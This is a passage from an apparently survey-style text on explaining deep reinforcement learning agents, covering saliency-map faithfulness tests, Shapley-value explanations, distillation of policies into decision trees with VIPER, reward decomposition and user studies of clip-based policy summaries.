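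Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the formula for $S_\pi$, which adds up the changes in all the outputs. When they scored only the change for the chosen action, the maps became far more dependent on the learned weights. Replacing the blur with black patches made hardly any difference. The original formula can mislead because it can assign saliency to a blur that has no effect on the policy. For example, if a blur raises both logits of a two-action agent by 3, from (2, 1) to (5, 4), the saliency is $\tfrac12(9+9) = 9$, but the probabilities of the two actions do not change.

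The other test measured whether the most salient pixels were enough to restore the agent's decision. Huber and colleagues started with a completely hidden screen and uncovered about 1.2% of it at a time, beginning with the pixels the map ranked highest. After each step they recorded the network's output for the action it had originally chosen. If the map is faithful, this output should rise early, giving a large area under the curve. The table shows the mean area when black pixels hid the screen and the recorded output was the action's advantage.

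| Method | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 1.70 | 0.53 | 1.22 | 0.59 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 1.23 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| LIME (SLIC segments) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Blurring | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Random map | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The ranking of the methods depended on how the researchers hid pixels on the screen. SARFA appeared clearly best in three games when they used black pixels. When they used random pixels instead, a random map beat every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders, and the blurring method beat a random map only in Ms. Pac-Man. SARFA had made its maps with black patches. A version that used noise did much better on the random-pixel test but fell to about the level of a random map on the black-pixel test. Scores also varied widely from state to state.

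The best method also depended on which output the researchers measured. Occlusion Sensitivity did well on the full Q-value, which includes the value of the state regardless of the action. SARFA did better on the advantage, which leaves that value out. Every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the game's score, which is a good indicator of a state's value. A developer who wants to know why the agent turned left needs a map of the advantage, though that map only shows sensitivity to one kind of damage to the image.

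Researchers have also compared saliency maps with where people look. Saulières describes a 2021 study by Guo and colleagues in which agents' maps became more like human gaze as training progressed. This similarity cannot show that a map is faithful, since an agent may play well by using parts of the screen that people ignore.

### Shapley values

All these methods change one region or object at a time, or combine the effects of several changes by a rule of thumb. Shapley values combine them by a principled rule. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. To explain an agent, researchers treat the features of the state as the players and some number, such as the probability of an action, as the proceeds. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change it makes when it joins the features already known, taken over every order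 in which they could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $C$ is a set that doesn't contain feature $i$, and $v(C)$ is the number to be explained when only the features in $C$ are known.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give an example with two features. A self-driving car reaches a junction with a sign that shows the direction of its destination (right) and the distance (10 miles), and it turns right. Agent A follows the direction and guesses if it can't see it. Agent B can work out the turn from either feature. Their probabilities of turning right are:

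| Known features | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two features can be learned in only two orders. For agent A, learning the direction raises the probability from 0.5 to 1 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is $\tfrac12(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5$. The distance never changes the probability, so its value is 0. For agent B, learning either feature adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so the direction and the distance each get $\tfrac12(0.5 + 0) = 0.25$. For both agents, the values add up to 0.5, the total gain from knowing the sign. Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule satisfies a small set of fairness conditions, one of which is that the values add up to the total gain.

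The conditions guarantee a fair division of $v$, but they don't settle what $v$ should be. A trained network needs all its inputs, so someone has to decide what the agent "would do" without one of them. Beechey and colleagues call their framework SVERL, and it answers this by averaging the policy over the states that the agent actually visits:

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

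The term $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that an agent following its policy is in state $s'$, given the known features. Suppose the car's route has two junctions, with signs reading "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles". If only the 10-mile distance is known, the car must be at the first junction, where it always turns right. The direction and the distance therefore get 0.25 each.

They would get the same values even if the network ignored the distance. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that this way of averaging can credit a feature the model never uses if it is correlated with one the model does use. The alternative is to fill in the missing features at random from other states. This gives an unused feature zero, but the network has to respond to impossible signs such as "right, 2 miles". Atrey and colleagues found the same problem with blurred frames. Beechey and colleagues prefer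 to keep to real states, which is reasonable for finding out what information the behaviour depends on but could mislead a developer who wants to know which inputs the network uses.

### Explaining behaviour and explaining performance

Researchers had been using Shapley values on agents for several years, mostly by applying SHAP, a popular software package, to a policy or a value function. SHAP fills in missing features as though they were independent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) showed that applying SHAP to a value function has a further problem.

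Their example is a small grid in which going north is always best. The agent loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching the goal, so the return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. An observer who doesn't know where the agent is would predict a return of 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent goes north whatever it knows, so hiding the coordinate from it would not lower its return. The Shapley value measures the change in the observer's prediction, not the coordinate's effect on the agent's performance.

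Beechey and colleagues explain performance by hiding features from the agent, letting it act on what remains, and measuring the return. The local version hides them only in the state of interest, while the global version hides them in every state. The results can differ sharply from an explanation of behaviour. In the road example, both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the direction contributes 0 to the return even though it influences which way the car turns. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. With the same rewards as in the grid, the return is 9 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one, so guessing gives 4 on average. For agent A, the direction then contributes 5 and the distance 0.

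In a taxi game, Beechey and colleagues found that knowing the passenger's destination could reduce performance. A taxi that knew the destination but not where the passenger was waiting became more likely to drive to the destination with nobody on board. In a version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states, one square contributed far more than the others, and it was the only one that revealed exactly where the second mine was. Both results make sense, but these are problems where a person can check the answer by reasoning. They also warn that a Shapley value gives the size of a contribution, and that any explanation of why the feature contributed is a hypothesis to be tested, much as Atrey and colleagues had argued about saliency.

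The main practical obstacle is computation, since the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. Training also converged on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but nobody can calculate the exact values for this version, and a low training loss could mean that one network has learned to reproduce another's errors. Beechey and Şimşek have not yet tested the explanations on users. An 80-by-80 Atari frame has 6,400 pixels, so anyone applying the method to the agents in this section would probably have to group pixels into objects first.

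Other recent work applies these ideas more widely. Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the return with a measure of any behaviour a developer cares about. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP to the controller of an industrial compressed-air system. It computes SHAP values at each time step while pressure and demand follow a planned sweep, so an engineer can see how each input's influence changes with conditions. *ReShap* (2026) uses Shapley values to build a readable substitute for a trained policy, and repeats the warning that simply masking features can produce unfamiliar states and unreliable results.

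### What became of the criticism

Researchers have largely accepted Atrey and colleagues' criticism, and some have tried to build better experiments around the maps. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) object to the habit of picking a few frames from one trained agent and interpreting them by eye. They sum the saliency of the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average the sums over a fixed set of 50 labelled inputs. These averages form a profile that they can follow through training and compare between agents. Because the inputs stay the same, a change in the profile must come from the network's weights, not from the size or colour of an object.

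Beylier and colleagues then looked for differences in behaviour that matched the differences in the profiles. In one study, they trained agents with four algorithms on Atari games, and changed the colours of the bricks and score display in Breakout to see whether the profiles were related to robustness. In another, they varied the rewards in a custom version of Pong. In a third, they used a simulated human body that received both visual input and information about its own posture. They report that the profiles revealed differences between algorithms, unintended strategies encouraged by the reward, and overfitting to redundant senses, and that these corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour.

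This answers much of the complaint about subjective stories, and they also repeated their main results with several saliency methods. Interventions are still needed, because two algorithms can differ in their profiles and robustness without one difference causing the other, and several saliency methods can agree because they share a flaw.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that the underlying difficulty is that nobody knows independently how a trained network reaches its decisions, so there is no known answer to check an explanation against. They point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the experiment where they had planted the cue themselves.

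Their proposal follows a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor. The methods produced structure that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip worked. The Atari console used a chip from the same family, so Maier and colleagues rebuilt the console in software so that gradients can pass through it. Its memory and screen output exactly match those of an established emulator on all 64 supported games. A researcher can now use a gradient method to identify which byte of a game's program or memory is responsible for a pixel, and check the result against the console's known workings.

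A method that fails this test would be hard to trust on anything more complicated. Passing it would be weaker evidence, because Maier and colleagues fully know the mechanism of the console but not that of the agent playing on it. A trained network may store information in ways that have no counterpart in a hand-written program. To check an explanation of the agent itself, researchers still have to plant a cue, as in the hint-pixel experiment, or intervene in the game.

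## VIPER: copying a neural policy into a decision tree

A saliency map shows which parts of the screen matter to an agent, but not what the agent does with them. A decision tree gives the whole rule for choosing an action. Each internal node compares an input with a threshold (for example, whether the ball is more than 10 pixels above the paddle), and each leaf is an action. Anyone who knows the inputs can find the agent's action by starting at the top and following the result of each comparison down to a leaf.

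Trees are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an existing method on cart-pole, and after 200,000 practice runs its tree scored 104.3 out of 200. They therefore trained a neural network first and copied it into a tree with an algorithm they named VIPER. They mainly wanted policies that a computer can check mathematically, which is much easier with a tree than with a network.

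### The copying loop

The obvious way to copy a network is to record it playing and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. The trouble is that the tree will make small mistakes. In Pong, a mistake might leave the paddle lower than the network would ever let it get. The recording contains no such states, so the tree is likely to make another mistake, and the errors build up. VIPER avoids this by letting the tree play, an idea it takes from an earlier algorithm called DAgger:

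1. The network plays some episodes, and VIPER records the network's action in each state.
2. VIPER fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree plays some episodes. For every state it reaches, VIPER records what the network would have done there.
4. VIPER adds the new records to the old ones and fits a new tree to the whole pool.

VIPER repeats steps 3 and 4, then keeps the tree that does best in validation. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten episodes each.

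The third step matters a lot in practice. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 copies of trained networks. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, copies fitted only to the network's own episodes earned less reward than copies made with DAgger.

### Why some states count for more

DAgger treats every disagreement with the network as equally bad. VIPER gives each state a weight:

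$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, $V(s)$ equals that Q-value, so the weight is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. For example, if a state has two actions with Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9, the weight is 0.1 and the choice hardly matters. If a second state has Q-values of 1.0 and −5.0, the weight is 6.0. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a training set from the pool with probabilities proportional to the weights, so the second state is 60 times as likely to be drawn as the first. A small tree can't copy the network in every state, and this sampling pushes it to match the network where a wrong action would lose the most reward.

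The weight is an upper limit on how much value a mistake can lose. If three actions have Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and −5.0, the weight is 6.0, even though choosing the second action instead of the first would lose only 0.1. For networks that output action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities instead, so the weight depends on the probability the network assigns to its least likely action.

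Bastani and colleagues use a hypothetical corridor to show why counting a policy's disagreements with the best policy can mislead. A large reward lies just off the corridor near its left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. The best policy goes left and then turns off to reach the large reward. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy only at the turn but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly as much as the best policy.

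The weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, while DAgger's needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER's tree needed 127 nodes and DAgger's 3,459.

### Scores and proofs

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What the researchers verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21.0 | 21.0 | Robustness at five states |
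| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The tree never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200.0 | 200.0 | The pole stays up for ten steps |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The Atari Pong network received images, but the tree received numbers describing the ball and its own paddle. Bastani and colleagues had no exact model of the game, so they could not prove that the tree would win. They instead verified its robustness, meaning how far the inputs can move before the tree's action changes. This took under three seconds per state, while a tool for checking neural networks, applied to a separately trained network, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

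Toy Pong has a wall in place of the opponent, and its physics are fully known. The researchers combined the physics and the tree into one logical formula and had a solver search for a starting position from which the tree could lose. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. The researchers traced the fault to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a node at the top that picks a safer one. The solver then proved that the tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed is above a set minimum. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. This is a good example of a readable policy leading to a repair, since it is hard to see how anyone could add one rule to a neural network and be sure of the result.

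The cart-pole tree has a single question and two possible actions. Its safety proof uses a simplified, linear version of the physics and covers only ten steps. In a variant where the cart did not have to move to the right, the researchers also tried to prove that the system settles at its goal. It does not settle there with either the tree or the network, even though the tree had a perfect score. They got a provably stable tree only by copying a conventional controller instead of the network.

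### Two other routes to a readable policy

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, search for a short program instead of fitting a tree. A person supplies a sketch, which limits the form the program can take. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed standard feedback controllers joined by if-then conditions. The algorithm looks for the program whose outputs are closest to those of a trained network. It compares the two on a set of situations, to which it adds those the program itself gets into, much as VIPER does. Without those additions, a 12-hour search found no program that could finish a lap.

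One resulting program controls acceleration with only two of the 29 sensors. It aims for one engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and a slightly lower one otherwise. The programs were slower than the network, at 61.56 seconds a lap against 54.27 on the easier track and 2:38.87 against 1:49.66 on the harder one. But they finished all four tracks they had not been trained on, while the network crashed on every one. This difference is an advantage for racing on new tracks, but it also means that the programs cannot be used to explain why the network crashes.

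*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) makes the inputs readable before training starts. One component lists the objects on the screen and their positions. Another computes a fixed set of relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to act on these named concepts alone, and VIPER then copies it into a decision tree.

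In Pong, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a short delay, so the vertical positions of that paddle and the ball are almost perfectly correlated (0.996). The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable cue.

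They tested this by hiding the opponent while it kept playing. Both the concept-based agents and ordinary networks trained on images then scored no better than random play. Saliency maps of the ordinary networks had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible. Hiding a paddle makes the screen unlike anything in training, so unfamiliarity could explain part of the networks' failure. The researchers also built a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball.

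To repair the concept-based agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects and trained it without that cue. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden, and it scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before. Few explanation methods have a result this complete, with a particular cue identified, an intervention supporting the explanation, and the fault fixed by removing the cue. However, the opponent was not the only concept removed.

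The method depends on someone choosing suitable concepts. The experiments use almost perfect object positions read from the console's memory, and the list of relations includes none that describe a maze, though an agent needs them in Ms. Pac-Man.

### Whether the copy is true of the network

A tree can match a network in every state the two have visited but differ from it elsewhere, and its score won't show this. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that performance alone does not show how well a copy matches or explains the original, and also measures fidelity, here the share of states in which the copy picks the same action. In small problems, fidelity can be measured on a grid covering the whole state space, but larger problems require a sample of states, which may miss the unusual situations where an explanation is most needed.

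Two results show that a good copy can still behave differently from the original. Bastani and colleagues note that the losing position in toy Pong was a fault of the tree, not the network, so someone using the tree to debug the network would have looked for a problem that wasn't there. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied a network that scored 149 on a moon-landing task into a tree that scored 233. Since the tree performed better, it must have been acting differently from the network.

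The Atari Pong tree may be another case. It had no information about the opponent's paddle, while the network received the whole screen as input. If the network relied on the opponent's paddle, as Delfosse and colleagues' agents did, the tree achieved the same perfect score from other information.

The objection does not apply if the tree replaces the network, which is how Bastani and colleagues intend it to be used. Their tree lost no performance on Pong and about 4% on half-cheetah. The loss can be much larger, as with Ringer and Tokic's half-cheetah tree, which was limited to 1,024 leaves and scored 5,023 against its network's 8,898.

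The objection still applies when the network continues to choose the actions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a system that bases its explanations of an agent's behaviour on a tree copied from the agent. *ReShap* fits its copies only to states that the original policy visits, never to states that the copy reaches. One of its Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout the recorded episodes, so a rule that always chose that action would have matched it perfectly in those episodes.

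### Whether anyone can read the tree

The trees in that comparison were at most 16 levels deep, so a person could trace a single Pong move through at most 16 comparisons. Understanding the whole policy would mean keeping 385 rules in mind, one for each leaf of the 769-node tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore does not count VIPER's deep trees as interpretable. The half-cheetah tree, with 9,757 nodes, is hardly readable for a person, though a computer can still process it.

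Researchers often just set a size limit. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling, caps their depth at 4 because people struggle with large ones. Ringer and Tokic instead use a pruning algorithm that removes the least-visited nodes, runs the tree again, and restores any node whose removal lowers the return too much. It cut a cart-pole tree to six leaves with no loss of performance. On a moon-landing task, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236.5 and one with 32 leaves scored 206.4, though scores varied widely between episodes. But the algorithm checks only the return, so a pruned tree may be easier to read but less faithful to the network.

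A tree's inputs matter at least as much as its size. In a tree over raw pixels, a node might test whether one pixel is brighter than some value. A ball can be anywhere on the screen, so the tree would need many such tests to locate it, and no single test would mean much to a reader. All the Pong trees described here avoid this by using object positions. *ReShap* starts from images, but its trees use 16 unnamed features computed by a neural network, so much of what needs explaining is still inside a network.

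Even object positions may not be enough as inputs. An ordinary tree compares one number at a time with a constant, so it can only approximate "the ball is above the paddle" with a long series of tests on the two heights. If the difference between the heights is itself an input, the tree needs only one test. When Delfosse and colleagues removed such relations from the inputs, their tree-based agents did worse on six of nine games, while the network versions did noticeably worse on only one.

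Kohler and colleagues compared trees with linear policies, small networks and trees whose nodes combine several inputs. No type was best on every task. A tree gave the best balance of score and simplicity on Pong, a small network did so on a moon-landing task, and none of the policies they tried solved Seaquest, whose states consist of 180 numbers. They measured simplicity by the time needed to compute one action and the size of the policy written out as plain code. Trees computed actions quickly, but a compact network could take up less code. Neither measure involves human readers, and Ringer and Tokic also judged readability only by counting leaves. EvalXRL, a planned benchmark, is meant to test how well trees help with debugging.

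### Rules that correct a network, and trees that explain a shield

More recent work uses readable rules but keeps the network. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that first extracts rules describing parts of a trained policy, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" in Pac-Man. It extends these rules using symmetries supplied by a person, in this case to the other three directions, and then makes the agent obey the extended rules. If the return rises significantly, the network had learned something in one situation and failed to apply it in equivalent ones.

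Across 11 tasks, between 5% and 16% of the extended rule sets exposed a weakness of this kind. Combining the useful ones raised the average return in every task, though only slightly in the road intersection task. The paper reports the largest gain, 273%, on a highway task, but its average returns for that task (48.1 without the rules and 193.8 with them) imply a gain of 303%. Training the network for twice as long gave an average return of only 74.3.

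These repairs are large and required no retraining, but it is less clear that they came from understanding the policy. In three of the five driving tasks, including the one with the largest gain, randomly generated rules exposed more weaknesses than the extended rules did. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their symmetries may not suit those tasks, or that the policies have other kinds of fault. They did not report how much a combination of random rules would have raised the return.

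In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) apply trees to a shield, a component that blocks any action whose risk of breaking a safety rule is too high. A shield is usually a huge table of states and permitted actions, which is as hard to read as a network. They replace one big tree with a series of smaller explanations. The first tree sorts states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. A second shows which actions the shield permits in the current kind of state. If a user asks about a blocked action, a third diagram shows what could happen after it. In one example, a car 4 metres from an obstacle must not keep its speed, because after one more step even braking would not prevent a collision.

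In the largest highway case, the table had 232,216 entries and a single tree had 555 nodes. The first tree in the series had 57 nodes, and trees of the second kind averaged about 45. There is little risk that the first tree copies the shield unfaithfully, because the shield covers a finite set of states and Rieder and colleagues require the tree to classify every one correctly. This requires a model of the environment, which a shield needs anyway. The trees explain why an action was forbidden, but not why the network chose a particular action from those permitted. The researchers have not yet tested the explanations on users.

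## Reward breakdowns, video summaries and counterfactual images tested on people

Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested their trees on users, but researchers have tested several other explanation methods on more than 400 people in total. Reward decomposition divides an agent's expected return into separate kinds of reward. HIGHLIGHTS and ASQ-IT select short videos of the agent acting. Counterfactual images show an altered game screen on which the agent would act differently. Most of the studies measured how well people understood the agent and asked what they thought of the explanation, and the two results often did not match.

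### Splitting the Q-value by kind of reward

Many reward functions are sums. A simulated moon lander, for instance, might lose points for crashing and for burning fuel, and gain points for getting closer to the landing pad. An ordinary agent receives only the total. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues give the agent each component of the reward separately, and it learns one Q-value per component. The components add up to the usual Q-value:

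$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent still takes the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, the method subtracts one set of components from the other:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Suppose the lander has to choose between actions A and B:

| | Crash | Fuel | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | −2 | −3 | 4 | −1 |
| Action B | −9 | −1 | 5 | −5 |
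| Difference (A − B) | +7 | −2 | −1 | +4 |

The agent chooses A because A's advantage in avoiding crashes (7) outweighs its disadvantages in fuel use and progress (3 in total).

Three differences are easy to read, but some games have ten or more kinds of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps just enough differences to justify the choice. Let $d$ be the total size of the disadvantages. The positive part of the explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more than $d$. In the example, $d = 3$, so MSX⁺ contains only the crash component.

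The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why every advantage in MSX⁺ is needed. It takes the sum of those advantages without the smallest one,

$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c \; - \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c$$

and finds the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size is greater than $v$, preferring larger ones. In the example $v = 7 - 7 = 0$, so one disadvantage is enough, and the larger one is fuel. The full explanation is that the agent chose A to avoid a crash, despite the fuel. If the differences were +5, +4, −6 and −1, then $d$ would be 7 and both advantages would be needed. Without the 4, the remaining advantage of 5 would lose to the disadvantage of 6 alone, so MSX⁻ would contain just that disadvantage.

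### Getting the components right

The breakdown is faithful only if each $Q_c$ describes the policy that the agent actually follows. After each step, Juozapaitis and colleagues' algorithm works out which next action has the highest total, and uses that same action to update every component:

$$y_c = r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

HRA, an earlier algorithm designed to speed up learning, updates its estimate for each reward component as if the agent would then act only to maximize that component. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. The breakdown showed that the predicted treasure reward was about the same for every move, but moves that didn't take the treasure and end the episode also had some predicted gold. The agent had added the gold and treasure estimates together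 even though they assumed different future routes.

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that their own update converges to the correct components when the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. The proof does not cover neural networks. However, the grid world was small enough to calculate the true values, and their networks' components came very close to them, while HRA's did not.

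A moon-landing task had eight reward components, including shaping rewards, which are extra points meant to guide learning, for things like low speed and closeness to the pad. To the researchers' surprise, the breakdown showed that these shaping rewards almost entirely determined the agent's choices even near the ground, where crashing should have been the main concern. The agent still landed safely, so the result was a warning about the reward more than a sign of faulty behaviour.

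They also noticed that HRA gave large positive values to components that could only be penalties, such as the one for high speed. They traced this to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. It produced small positive values early in training, and these grew because the network's own estimates fed into its later targets. A single total would probably have hidden the error, because it doesn't show the sign of each component. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, later extended decomposition to many actor-critic algorithms, also to help developers find out why learning fails.

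### Reward bars in a strategy game

Juozapaitis and colleagues aimed their work at experts and did not run a user study. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition on 124 people at a university, none of whom had taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent's tank must attack one of the objects on the map. They gave the agent six kinds of reward, such as for damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one.

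One group saw the agent's reward components as a bar chart for each action. A second saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

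People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group. Across all four groups, those who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than those who hadn't. The gain from saliency maps was only marginally significant. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Part of the gain from reward bars may come from the tutorial, which described them as the AI's prediction of its future score. Participants earned marks for writing that the agent maximised its score and extra marks for adding that it looked to the future.

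Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, gave better evidence of understanding when they found a real defect, which Anderson and colleagues call "paranoia". The agent expected heavy penalties for damaging its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy, and even though it never attacked a friend if it had any other option. The cause was the learning algorithm, a version of SARSA, which updates its estimates using the actions the agent takes during training, including random ones. The estimates therefore included penalties for accidents that stopped once training and exploration ended. For this reason, Juozapaitis and colleagues had rejected SARSA for explanations. The bars accurately showed estimates that were wrong about the agent's future.

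The results were much less favourable when participants predicted the agent's actions. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation, and no group improved over the session. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. At one of these, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. At every decision, having both explanations added more time than reward bars alone and saliency maps alone added in total. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

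At another decision, everyone who had only reward bars predicted wrongly. The agent's own health was important there, but only the saliency maps showed this. Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand, since at four decisions at least 75% of the control group had predicted correctly without any.

### Choosing which clips to show

A reward breakdown explains one decision. Someone who has to decide whether to use an agent at all needs an idea of how it behaves in general, and watching it for hours is impractical. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select a few clips automatically. They measure the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

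$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

VIPER weights states in much the same way as HIGHLIGHTS. While the agent plays, HIGHLIGHTS keeps a list of the most important states so far and saves the moments around each one. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulated games.

The most important states may all look alike. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. A moderately important state can stay in the summary as long as no similar state is more important.

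They tested the summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. The agents calculated Q-values from seven hand-made features rather than with deep networks, but HIGHLIGHTS needs only the Q-values. Participants recruited online watched summaries of two agents and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better one. The summaries did not show the score.

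In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled people about the pair that should have been the easiest, probably because the best agent took more risks early on and people thought it was about to be caught. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did even better on the hardest pair.

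In the second experiment, people chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident in their choices. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

They point out two weaknesses in the method. Like VIPER's weight, the gap can be large because of one terrible action that the agent would never consider. The Q-values also come from the agent, so a badly trained agent may fail to mark the states where its behaviour would worry a person.

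Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use several criteria to choose which moments to show, including how often a situation occurs and how uncertain the agent is in it. They tried these on three agents for Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river to reach lily pads. The "optimized" agent learned to reach high levels. The "high-vision" agent survived as long but crossed the road more slowly, so it did not get as far. The "fear-water" agent spent most of its time on the road and on the grass before the river, until a car hit it. A good summary has to show that the second agent was slow and the third avoided the river, because a table of scores would only rank both below the first.

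### Letting the user ask for clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the user choose what kind of clips to see, whereas HIGHLIGHTS makes the selection for the viewer. The test case is a simulated motorway where the agent drives one of the cars. The user uses drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start and end, and can add a condition on what happens in between. For example, the user might ask for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car, at some point is no longer behind a car, and ends in lane 4.

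ASQ-IT translates this into a formula of temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time:

$$(\text{lane 1} \land \text{behind}) \;\land\; F\,\neg\,\text{behind} \;\land\; F\,G\,\text{lane 4}$$

$F$ means "at some point" and $G$ means "from here to the end of the clip". The program turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a recording one state at a time and accepts it if it satisfies the formula. The program reads forward to find the end of a matching clip, then backward to find the beginning. It needs only recordings of the agent, not the network or its Q-values, but an expert must define the menu terms, such as "behind", beforehand.

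In a first study, 40 lay people had to match queries with videos or with descriptions in words. About 90% of answers were correct on four of the six questions, where guessing would have given 25%. Nearly all the errors came from confusing positions (such as "behind" and "in front of") or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

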